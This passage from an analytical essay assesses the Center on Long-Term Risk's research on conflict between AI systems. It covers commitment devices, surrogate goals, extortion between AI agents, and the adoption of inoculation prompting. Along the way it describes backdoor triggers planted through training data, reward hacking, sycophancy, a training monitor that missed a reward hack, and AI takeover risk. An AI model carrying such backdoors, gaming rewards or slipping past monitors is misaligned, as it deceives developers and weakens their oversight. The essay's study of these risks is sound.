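The second argument matters most for AI conflict, but it is weaker when threats are destructive. If two companies can each extort 3 from the other, the payments cancel out, but if each sometimes refuses and suffers the threatened harm, nothing offsets the damage. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* concedes that the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, but adds that destructive abilities often cancel out through deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is a single case, and an uncomfortable one to rely on if the worry is a rare catastrophe. The argument also assumes that both sides acquire the skill at about the same time.

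*Cooperative AI* offers a different defence, which is that these abilities are being developed outside the field anyway. If so, restraint by a few researchers would prevent little harm, and they would do more good by studying how to steer the abilities as they emerge. But this defence covers only abilities that others would soon develop without them, which might not include a new way of making threats credible.

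To know whether progress is differential, researchers have to measure it. Clifton and Martin presented early-stage work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents a later measure, which scores how well an agent achieves mutual gains across many environments and partners. It uses settings chosen so that an agent does well only by taking opportunities for mutual gain.

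That makes it a cleaner test of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the agent has also become better at coercion. An agent that had improved at both promises and threats would score higher. Measuring differential progress would require a second set of scenarios, in which an agent can gain by extortion, run on the same agent before and after the same change.

### Six questions to ask of a measure

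Until such measurements exist, developers and researchers have to rely on judgement. The dangers described so far suggest six questions.

1. **Who gains the ability first?** A target that can commit first can bind itself to refuse all threats, which makes threatening it pointless. An attacker that can commit first can make the threat before the target has bound itself.
2. **Does it make threats more credible, or only conditional cooperation?** "I will cooperate if you have promised the same" is hard to use for extortion. "I will attack unless you pay" is extortion.
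3. **Does it shift demands?** If both sides demand more, their demands are more likely to clash.
4. **Does it make one side exploitable?** A generous commitment can be costly if others adapt to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions the American restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer got some of the blame for its bankruptcy.
5. **What does publication reveal?** An attacker can read a paper on credible commitments too.
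6. **Can anyone undo the change?** During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because it would have been so hard to stop.

The third and fourth questions come from DiGiovanni, who names higher demands and exploitability as two ways that attempts to reduce conflict can backfire. The sixth is harder to answer than it looks, because a formal power to intervene may not be enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

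The answers differ a good deal between three measures that might reduce conflict.

| Question | Training models to concede more | Better verification of commitments | Surrogate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains first? | The trained model's rivals | Whoever can first prove its commitments | The target, once others can check its policy |
| More credible threats? | No, but weaker threats succeed | Yes, unless it covers only mutual promises | Hardly |
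| Shifted demands? | Lower on one side, perhaps higher on the other | Perhaps higher | Almost none, if the design works |
| One side exploitable? | Yes | The side that can't commit | Yes, if it misjudges the attacker's costs |
| What does publication reveal? | Which models give in | How to make threats believable | What to threaten, which is intended |
| Reversible? | For later models, but not for past deals | Hardly, once the method is public | More easily for a policy than for a changed goal |

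### Training models to concede more

Training the agent to concede more readily is the most obvious way to prevent clashes, and it does worst on these questions. Suppose the company trains its agent to pay whenever the expected harm is more than half of the demand. At the original 20% credibility, the expected harm is 2 and half of the demand is 1.5, so the agent gives in to a threat that used to fail, although the attacker's technology is no better. The most the attacker can extract rises from 2 to 4.

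The same happens in ordinary bargaining. For example, Bob offered Alice 21 units because her AI had committed to accepting anything above 20. In an abstract listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny and colleagues describe a "fundamental tradeoff between exploitability and cooperative robustness" that even their flexible agents couldn't avoid.

If every developer made the same change at the same time, no company would fall behind the others, and fewer of their agents' demands would clash. But the agents would all be easier targets for anyone outside the arrangement. It would be better to train a model to be more flexible about how to share a gain but no more willing to give in to threats. The model would have to tell threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann considers an unsolved research problem.

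### Better verification of commitments

The opening example used a general method for proving commitments. Whether such a method helps depends mostly on which commitments it can prove. A court will enforce a sales contract, but not a threat to burn down a shop unless its owner pays. A registry for AI agents could similarly certify only commitments that both sides had accepted. The attacker's threat would then stay 20% credible, because the company would never agree to register it.

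But requiring two signatures isn't enough to prevent coercion. Two suppliers could sign and register a joint commitment to cut off a third company unless it paid them, and this threat would be more credible than one either could make alone. The registry would also need a rule about commitments that harm anyone who hasn't signed, and someone with the authority to apply it.

Records of past behaviour are another option. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. An extortionist could also build a reputation, by carrying out threats. But it would have to accept the losses from carrying out each threat and escape punishment for it, so this may be less attractive than proving a commitment in advance.

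Verification can also weaken human control. Some threats are credible only if no person can intervene, so better ways to prove this give an attacker more reason to take people out of the decision. In the game of chicken, a driver has little reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Verification that reveals less may therefore sometimes be safer, although it makes honest promises harder to believe.

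### Surrogate goals

Suppose the five companies in the example all give their agents a surrogate goal and respond to threats against it as they would to equally credible threats against the business. With credibility at 50%, the four that used to pay still pay 3 each. The fifth still refuses, but it loses nothing of value when the attacker carries out the threat. The average loss falls from 3.4 to 2.4 because the damage is gone, but extortion is as profitable as before.

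A surrogate goal therefore protects against the harm from threats, not against coercion itself. That is a reasonable aim for people who, like CLR, mainly fear carried-out threats, but it offers little to someone who mainly fears that AIs will make extortion common. The design also has known weaknesses, including private information about the attacker's costs and the temptation to demand more once failure is less harmful.

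Two of the table's columns also depend on each other. An attacker will threaten the surrogate goal only after verifying that the target responds to such threats. Suppose developers build a general verification method for this purpose, and it also raises the credibility of threats from 20% to 50%. Before, nobody made the threat and the companies lost nothing, but now they lose 2.4 on average, even with surrogate goals. Combining the surrogate goal with this verification method is therefore harmful, although the surrogate goal alone is not.

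A narrower method might avoid this. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether others could verify that an AI's goals have changed without checking how it would respond to every possible commitment. Such a method would be safer if it couldn't also certify threats, but an attacker might try to use the method to prove that it had adopted a goal of punishing those who refuse its demands.

### Strategic readiness

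The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how measures can backfire, in work it calls strategic readiness. It says that in 2025 it developed frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene against s-risks. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions under which developers could safely adopt its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements, and to watch for signs that the time had come. It hoped to hire one researcher for this.

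Most of the results are not public. One exception is DiGiovanni's short memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, which separates two conditions a measure must meet to be reliably good. Outcome robustness means that changing the target, such as the number of carried-out threats, would be good overall. Implementation robustness means that the measure changes the target in the intended direction and has no side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni warns that people often check one and forget the other.

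Teaching models to concede more is meant to reduce wars between AIs, which would probably be good. But the training could fail to reduce wars if rivals responded by demanding more, and even if it succeeded, it could make extortion more common. A surrogate goal, by contrast, is designed to have little effect on demands, but it is uncertain whether this would hold in real AI development.

CLR plans not to offer its research benchmark to companies as a training target, which is a rare public example of such caution affecting a decision. DiGiovanni is concerned that better conceptual reasoning would have harmful uses too. A model that can spot a subtle flaw in an argument about bargaining could also design a better threat.

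CLR's decision to withhold the benchmark follows the Cooperative AI Foundation's advice to err on the side of caution, since publication is often irreversible. But outsiders can't check whether the benchmark is any good, and companies miss a chance to improve the reasoning that DiGiovanni finds lacking in current models. Withholding it may also prevent little harm, given how much effort companies already put into improving their models' reasoning. Still, CLR can release the benchmark later.

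### How far to trust the answers

Nobody has shown that questions like these predict which measures will backfire. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells its students that the question of what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer", and outsiders cannot assess CLR's frameworks because they are unpublished. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends starting now to demonstrate the risks and benefits of commitment devices, before agents with them become common.

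One such study could give some pairs of agents a device that lets either agent bind itself alone, others a device that works only if both agree, and a third group no device. Researchers would count the deals and successful threats in each group. If the joint device produced more deals without more successful threats, that would support using the second question. It would be weaker evidence about AIs clever enough to find uses for the device that the researchers hadn't thought of.

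Long-run effects are much harder to judge. In the post *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't tell whether most measures improve the distant future. He represents our uncertainty as a set of probability estimates, none better supported than the others, and counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set.

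His example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AIs from causing harm even if they are misaligned. He guesses that this work could lower the chance that rogue AIs permanently determine the future by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance by making companies complacent. The numbers are deliberately rough. He argues that we have no good reason to choose a more precise estimate, and that the work is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

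Two problems keep the range wide. Categories such as "misaligned AI takes over" cover futures of very different value. We also haven't thought of every possibility, and the ones we have thought of may be a biased sample. For example, a researcher who wants to act may more easily come up with reasons why acting would help. The six questions, too, cover only the kinds of backfire that somebody has already imagined.

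Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers DiGiovanni quotes, think the uncertainty is less severe. They don't believe any reasonable estimate would put the benefits of work on AI risk close to zero. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could do harm.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, the questions can still help identify more immediate problems. Testers could measure within weeks whether a training change makes a model pay extortionists more often, and he accepts that we can usually estimate local effects well enough to act on them. His argument also doesn't favor caution, because if nobody can compare a measure with doing nothing, nobody can say that doing nothing is safer.

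## How much has this work changed so far?

Work on conflict between AI systems can have effects at four levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence because success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a group may publish a good paper that nobody reads, or a company may adopt a method that turns out not to help.

- Outputs are the papers, tests and courses that a group produces. A list of publications is enough to establish them.
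- Attention means that other people read the work, cite it or build on it. It counts for more when those people have no ties to the original group.
- Adoption, or uptake, means that a developer, government or standard-setter uses the work. The best evidence is a document in which the adopter confirms this and names the source.
- Reduced risk means less conflict, or less destructive conflict, than there would otherwise have been. To establish it, researchers would have to compare disputes with and without the measure.

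CLR has produced a lot of work and received a fair amount of attention. It also helped develop inoculation prompting, which a leading AI company now uses in training. None of this is yet evidence that conflict between AI systems has become less likely.

### Money and people

CLR is a small organisation. The regulator for England and Wales gives these totals in the Charity Commission's *Financial history*:

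| Period ending | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 31 December 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 31 December 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

The first row covers almost 18 months, because the accounts in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022) start in July 2021. CLR's average monthly income rose in 2023 and fell back in 2024.

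The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) appealed for $400,000 for 2026. That is 11–14% of the core spending in *CLR Budget 2024*, which gives two versions of that year's total, $2.9 million and $3.7 million, with more than half going to staff. CLR wanted the money for up to three experimental researchers, one researcher on strategic readiness, a community coordinator, computing, and reserves to last 12 months. None of the new posts was for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

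In a mid-2026 advertisement for its online course, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that about 2.5 full-time researchers in total were working on SPIs. That is very few people to develop a theory, design tests and persuade several companies.

CLR also changed research leaders twice in 2025. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as interim research director. Taylor left at the end of August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the experimental work. CLR reported that departures in 2024 and 2025 had forced it to set aside most of its community-building.

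The budgets of CLR, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's lab can't simply be added up, because money moves between them. The Foundation gave the lab $500,000 to get started, and Tan and colleagues list the Foundation among the funders of CLR's paper on inoculation prompting. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026), CLR's institutional donors include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds the Foundation.

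### The strongest case of adoption

In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model to show a bad trait during training so that it is less likely to show the trait afterwards. A paper on the method from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came out in October 2025. Three of the paper's seven authors had joined CLR as summer fellows only at the end of June (CLR, *Summer Update 2025*, 2025).

The method reduced the effect of planted backdoors as well as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers whose requests contained a secret trigger and 6,000 secure answers whose requests didn't. Normally, this training would make the model malicious when the trigger appeared. The trigger had much less effect if the training instruction told the model to be evil only when it saw "an unusual token", even though the instruction didn't identify the trigger. All these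 experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they left open whether the method would work in reinforcement learning.

Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar, who were in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, were testing the same idea with colleagues from several organisations. They tried it on four bad habits:

- writing code that only passes the visible test,
- relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews,
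- agreeing with a user's wrong answer in maths,
- replying abusively on Reddit.

They also measured whether models still learned the useful skill in the data, which CLR's team had not done for new skills. They found that researchers can choose an instruction with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In their tests, the correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction brought out and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

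The two teams seem to have reached the idea independently. Wichers and colleagues, who posted their summary on Anthropic's research blog on 16 October 2025, write in their acknowledgements that Daniel Tan suggested the name after they discovered the overlap. They also point to concurrent work by Ariana Azarbal and others, who applied a similar method in reinforcement learning. That third paper shares three authors with theirs, so it is not fully independent.

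Anthropic later tested the method in conditions closer to real training than CLR's experiments, in which researchers supplied the bad examples. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note by one of the technique's co-authors, cites Anthropic's paper as showing that inoculation can prevent the misalignment that follows from naturally occurring reward hacking.

Anthropic has confirmed in its risk reports that it has used inoculation prompting to train production models. In February 2026, it reported using the method in its "highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it described the method as a backup to checks on the training tasks and monitoring of the data in training Claude Mythos Preview.

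The method's adoption is well documented, but there is little documented evidence that it was adopted from CLR. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic attributes the method to its own research and links to the paper by Wichers and colleagues. Readers would have to follow that link to learn that CLR's team had also studied the method.

### How much credit does CLR deserve?

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a method that others would eventually have found, a simple estimate is

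credit = *N* × benefit of one month's use

where *N* is the number of months by which the work brought forward the method's use. If nobody else would have published inoculation prompting until a year later, CLR could claim 12 months of use. But another team published it in the same month, so *N* is close to zero.

CLR's paper may have had some effect on the date, because Anthropic might have been slower to trust a method with only one paper behind it. As a rough guess, there is an 80% chance that CLR's paper made no difference, a 15% chance that it saved three months and a 5% chance that it saved a year. The average saving is then 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.05 months. Doubling the 15% and 5% chances would still give only about two months.

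By the same reasoning, Wichers and his co-authors get almost no credit, since CLR would have published without them. That leaves almost no credit for anyone, which seems odd for a useful method. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. If the method is worth 100 and either team could have produced it alone, the first team to arrive adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 50 on average.

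The two calculations are useful for different decisions. A donor deciding whether to fund more work of this kind should consider what would have happened without it, and simultaneous discovery suggests that others would have covered this topic anyway. Someone judging whether CLR's researchers choose good problems should give them a fair share of the credit, because a leading company soon found the same idea useful.

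CLR may have a stronger claim to influence through earlier work. Warncke was a lead author of the 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic has documented its use of that finding. Its April 2026 report lists emergent misalignment among the ways that training can go wrong. Anthropic also tested its monitoring on several training datasets from earlier papers on the subject, and the monitoring reliably detected all of them.

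The finding surprised many researchers, so *N* is probably larger than for inoculation prompting, but CLR's partners may deserve most of the credit. If the project would have taken two months longer without CLR's people, CLR deserves credit for those two months, even if outsiders would have needed another year to make the discovery.

### What is a month of inoculation worth?

The effect of inoculation is hard to estimate because Anthropic uses several measures against reward hacking at once and doesn't report how much inoculation adds. Except when operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 showed about as much behaviour related to reward hacking as earlier models did, despite far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic believes it reduced the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview but did not eliminate them. Other measures could account for most of these results.

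Inoculation prompting can also interfere with other safeguards. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as allowed.

Follow-up research has made the method look less dependable. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could become misaligned again when a prompt resembled their training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite a further study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They then try to keep users from bringing the trait back:

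1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and teach it to stand for the bad trait, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
2. Use that token as the inoculation instruction during fine-tuning.
3. Remove the token before releasing the model, so that nobody can type it.

After stratified inoculation, the earlier method, models given the original English instruction produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time in the informative comparisons. With the removable token, the rate was at most 8%. In one model trained on reckless sports advice, it fell from 32% to 0.1%.

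However, the new method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and it hides the trait instead of deleting it. An attacker with access to the model's weights could search for a prompt that brought much of the trait back, and this search worked on two of the three models tested.

This research is good evidence that CLR's work has attracted attention. Dymkiewicz and colleagues list CLR's paper as published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. But some of the attention comes from people who were already involved. David Africa also co-wrote CLR's original paper, and two of the main criticisms and improvements, on conditionalisation and adapters, came from CLR. CLR may deserve more credit for finding flaws in the method than for the method itself, since a company that already uses a technique needs to know where it fails.

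Anthropic uses inoculation against reward hacking and what may follow from it. No published test has measured its effect on spite or bargaining, so even if the method has a large benefit, it could reduce conflict between AI systems only slightly.

### Safe Pareto improvements: the reverse case

SPIs address conflict much more directly, but CLR's updates don't report any developer adopting them. So far CLR has produced an agenda, first tests and an unfinished benchmark, and the work has received a little attention from outside researchers, who commented on it at CLR's workshop.

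Adoption would be easy to recognise. A company could add material on SPIs to its training data, mention fallbacks for failed negotiations in its published rules, or test before release whether a model makes commitments that rule out SPIs. A private promise to keep SPIs possible would be weaker evidence, because outsiders couldn't tell what had changed.

If a company did adopt one of these measures, CLR could deserve much of the credit. So few people work in this area that, without CLR, the same proposal might not have appeared for several years.

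But those years would matter only if something went wrong during them. If advanced AIs would adopt SPIs without help, the benefit comes mainly from preventing lock-out. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose CLR's work brought a safeguard forward by four years, and without it there was a 5% chance each year that a developer would make a mistake that locked SPIs out. The chance of at least one such mistake in those four years would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 0.4%.

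The lack of adoption so far is weak evidence against surrogate goals, because no company has received a finished request and turned it down. It is stronger evidence that progress is slow, since Baumann introduced the idea publicly in 2017.

### Training researchers

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had four summer fellows in 2025 and eight in 2026. It also supervised 15 people in an outside mentoring programme in the first half of 2026. Of the eight fellows it lists for 2026, six work on model personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy. The fellowship therefore adds few people to the area where CLR says it is most short of them, which may be why it started the course.

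In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk called the growth of its community "modest". It had been in contact that year with more than 150 people who might contribute to its mission, and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable. Its former fellows had gone to organizations including the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy.

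Some of the people CLR trained or employed moved into influential positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races, left for OpenAI in 2022. Daniel Tan joined CLR's staff after his fellowship. He has been on sabbatical with another alignment team since May 2026, and the move may become permanent.

Such moves can spread ideas about conflict into places CLR can't reach, but a list of employers doesn't show that they did. Kokotajlo went to OpenAI to work on forecasting and governance. We would need to know what he changed there, and whether he would have gone anyway, to count his move as an effect on AI conflict. The inoculation paper is better evidence for the fellowship because three fellows produced something useful within months, though another team had the same result.

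### What outsiders and former staff have said

In a testimonial for CLR's 2023 fundraiser, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he was glad that somebody was doing this job and thought that CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognise. But he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on "what seem to me like obvious dead-ends", which he didn't name.

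Lukas Finnveden, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered CLR's research areas the most important for reducing future suffering and said he had learnt a lot from its work. Kokotajlo thought CLR did the best thinking anywhere on s-risks and cooperation between AIs. CLR chose all these testimonials, and one came from a former employee, so Soares's reservations may be the most informative part.

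Grants are another kind of assessment. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund presumably compared CLR with other ways of spending their money. But we can't tell from a grant what the funder expected or how satisfied it was afterwards. Support from Macroscopic Ventures is less independent, since Clifton now works there.

CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% after a funding shortfall, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. It attributed the shortfall to "recent events" rather than to a funder's judgment of its research, and its 2023 income exceeded its spending by about £1 million. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that donors had lost confidence in the work.

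Taylor left because she expected to do more good by working on other long-term priorities, and CLR explained that this was largely because she didn't share its suffering-focused ethics. She joined Forethought and intended to keep some involvement with s-risks. Her decision is consistent with the view of Clifton and his colleagues that the case for conflict research is stronger for people who prioritise s-risks. It is still a warning that someone who had led the work ranked it below the alternatives by her own values. Kokotajlo gave a practical reason for leaving, that forecasting AI is easier from inside a laboratory, and said he might return.

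CLR itself reported that its series on when technical work makes a difference "didn't get much engagement", and that most of its conflict group's research in 2022 had not yet reached the people it was for. This problem seems to have continued, since most of the results from the spite experiments and the strategic readiness frameworks are also unpublished.

### Can a quiet record be a good one?

One defence of this work is that its value lies in rare situations that haven't happened yet. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophic dispute between AIs, and developers have adopted a measure that would prevent half of such catastrophes. The measure would make a visible difference in only 1 case in 400, even if it was well worth having.

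That is a fair reply to anyone who asks CLR to name a war it has prevented. But a useless measure would have no prevented wars to show either, so the argument can't be used to distinguish good work from bad. It also doesn't excuse a lack of adoption. A fallback for clashing demands has to be in place before an emergency, so anyone can check beforehand whether it has been adopted, and could test whether it works by simulating disputes between AI systems with and without it.

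### The levers compared

The entries on credit in this table are rough judgements, and those on adoption rely partly on what CLR itself has reported.

| Lever | Adoption shown | Counterfactual credit | Link to conflict risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, in training two Claude models | Perhaps a month or two of earlier use | Indirect, and untested on spite or bargaining |
| Training that doesn't reward spite | None reported | None yet, as the main results are unpublished | Direct |
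| Company policies on commitments and SPIs | None reported | Possibly years, if a company acts | Direct, if early mistakes are likely |
| Tests of conflict-prone behaviour | Developers use related tests by other groups | Small so far, perhaps larger for tests of commitments | Direct, if results carry over to real disputes |
| Game theory | In research, not in deployed systems | Possibly years for SPIs, less for older ideas | Direct, if AIs can verify commitments |
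| Governance reports | Citations in three international documents | Perhaps months, as interest in AI agents was growing anyway | Weak, as most of the resulting advice concerns accidents |

The clearest cases of adoption are interventions with the weakest link to conflict, probably because companies adopt remedies for problems they already have. Reward hacking already makes coding assistants worse, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to try inoculation regardless of its views on s-risks. Few companies have yet lost money because two agents committed to incompatible demands. If businesses start to let agents negotiate contracts by themselves, such losses may become common enough for developers to want a remedy, and CLR would then find it much easier to persuade them to adopt one.
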